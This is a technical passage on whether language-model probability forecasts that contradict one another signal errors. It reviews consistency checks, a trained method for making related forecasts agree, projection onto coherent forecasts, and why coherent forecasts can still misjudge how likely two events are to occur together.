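Potash knew the correct probabilities, so he could also check whether contradictions indicate errors. Within every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right.

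The method used to read a probability from a model can also create contradictions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.29 when they were taken from the first token of the answer, and 0.12 when the model stated them as numbers. With first-token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

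### Making related forecasts agree

If contradictions reveal errors, removing them might make forecasts more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested this with GPT-4o mini by replacing some of its forecasts with nearby ones that satisfied a check. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but they were not reliably more accurate and did not reliably do better on other checks.

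Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with questions from ForecastBench. For each question, they generated related ones of three kinds: its negation, alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately, giving its reasons. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and reasons for a group of related questions and give new probabilities. The training loss combined the Brier score with penalties for contradictions and for moving far from the original forecasts.

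On 1,587 later questions, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%), and the three kinds of violation fell by 82–90%. The next table compares these results with those of other methods and of versions that leave out part of the method. "Sum violations" covers negations and sets of alternatives, and "chain violations" covers events that imply one another.

| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Chain violations |
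|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove the contradictions | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

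*Projection* replaces the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance. It removes every contradiction, but it improved accuracy much less than coherence. Yuan and colleagues explain why with an election example. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, which is contradictory because the second outcome implies the first. Projection sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and projection makes it worse.

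But projection can't make the two forecasts worse in total. Predd and colleagues prove that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. This holds for the Brier score and other continuous, strictly proper scores. With the Brier score, projection finds such an alternative. In the election example, projection lowers the sum of the two squared errors by at least 0.005 whatever happens. If the candidate loses, for instance, the sum falls from 0.41 to 0.405.

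This guarantee is of limited use because it covers the total score for the whole group, while Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question. Projection can make the forecast for that question worse while improving the forecasts for the generated ones. The guaranteed gain is also small, because it equals the squared distance that the forecasts move. Projection doesn't correct errors that cause no contradiction. If the model had given the candidate 0.90 and 0.80 when the true probabilities were 0.50 and 0.40, projection would have left both unchanged.

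The reasons contain information that projection doesn't use. One forecast may rest on recent polls and the other on a guess, and a model that reads both reasons can give more weight to the first. The table supports this explanation, because without the reasons the gain in accuracy was about the same as with projection.

The table also shows that coherence didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Without the penalty for contradictions, the Brier score was just as good, and reading ten answers to the same question worked about as well as reading answers to related ones. The plain average of ten answers wasn't significantly less accurate than the full method.

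### Coherent forecasts with the wrong dependence

None of the three kinds of relationship that Yuan and colleagues used covers how likely two logically unrelated events are to occur together. Checks that involve two such events do include their joint probability, but a forecaster can pass all of these checks by treating the events as independent.

For example, suppose two stocks each have a 0.16 chance of a sharp fall tomorrow, and the true chance that both fall sharply is 0.07. (Normally distributed returns with a correlation of about 0.57 would give this.) One forecaster knows each stock's chance of a sharp fall and multiplies the two to get the chance that both fall. Another gives almost the right probability for each of the four combinations of falling sharply or not, but these probabilities add up to 1.01.

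| | Truth | Independent forecast | Slightly incoherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall sharply | 0.07 | 0.0256 | 0.08 |
| Only the first | 0.09 | 0.1344 | 0.09 |
| Only the second | 0.09 | 0.1344 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.7056 | 0.75 |
| Guaranteed profit | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Expected Brier score above the truth's, summed over the four rows | 0 | 0.0079 | 0.0001 |

The independent forecast is coherent but understates the chance of a double fall by a factor of 2.7. The incoherent forecast has almost 80 times less excess error, yet a test for Dutch books would rank the independent forecast higher.

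Asking more questions about the same two stocks wouldn't reveal the error. If the independent forecaster used correct marginals for all four ranges of returns, its guaranteed profit would still be zero after all 44 of Andrews and Sarkar's questions about two stocks. It would also pass the ten checks on forecasting questions. It would put the chance that the second stock falls sharply if the first does at 0.16, which is consistent with its other answers, but the correct value is $0.07/0.16=0.44$.

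Coherence is necessary for a correct joint forecast but not sufficient. Incoherent answers can't all be right, because no joint distribution fits them. But if each fall has a fixed probability of 0.16, any probability from 0 to 0.16 that both happen is coherent, so the test gives no reason to prefer 0.07 to any other value in that range.

Andrews and Sarkar correlated coherence with accuracy on single stocks, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* correlated it with accuracy on single questions. Neither study tested whether more coherent models also give better probabilities for combinations of outcomes.

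*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty alongside other signals, because a model can be coherent and still have terrible beliefs. A model could bring this penalty to zero by multiplying the marginal probabilities whenever someone asks about two seemingly unrelated events. A joint log score on past events would penalise that shortcut if the events were in fact dependent.
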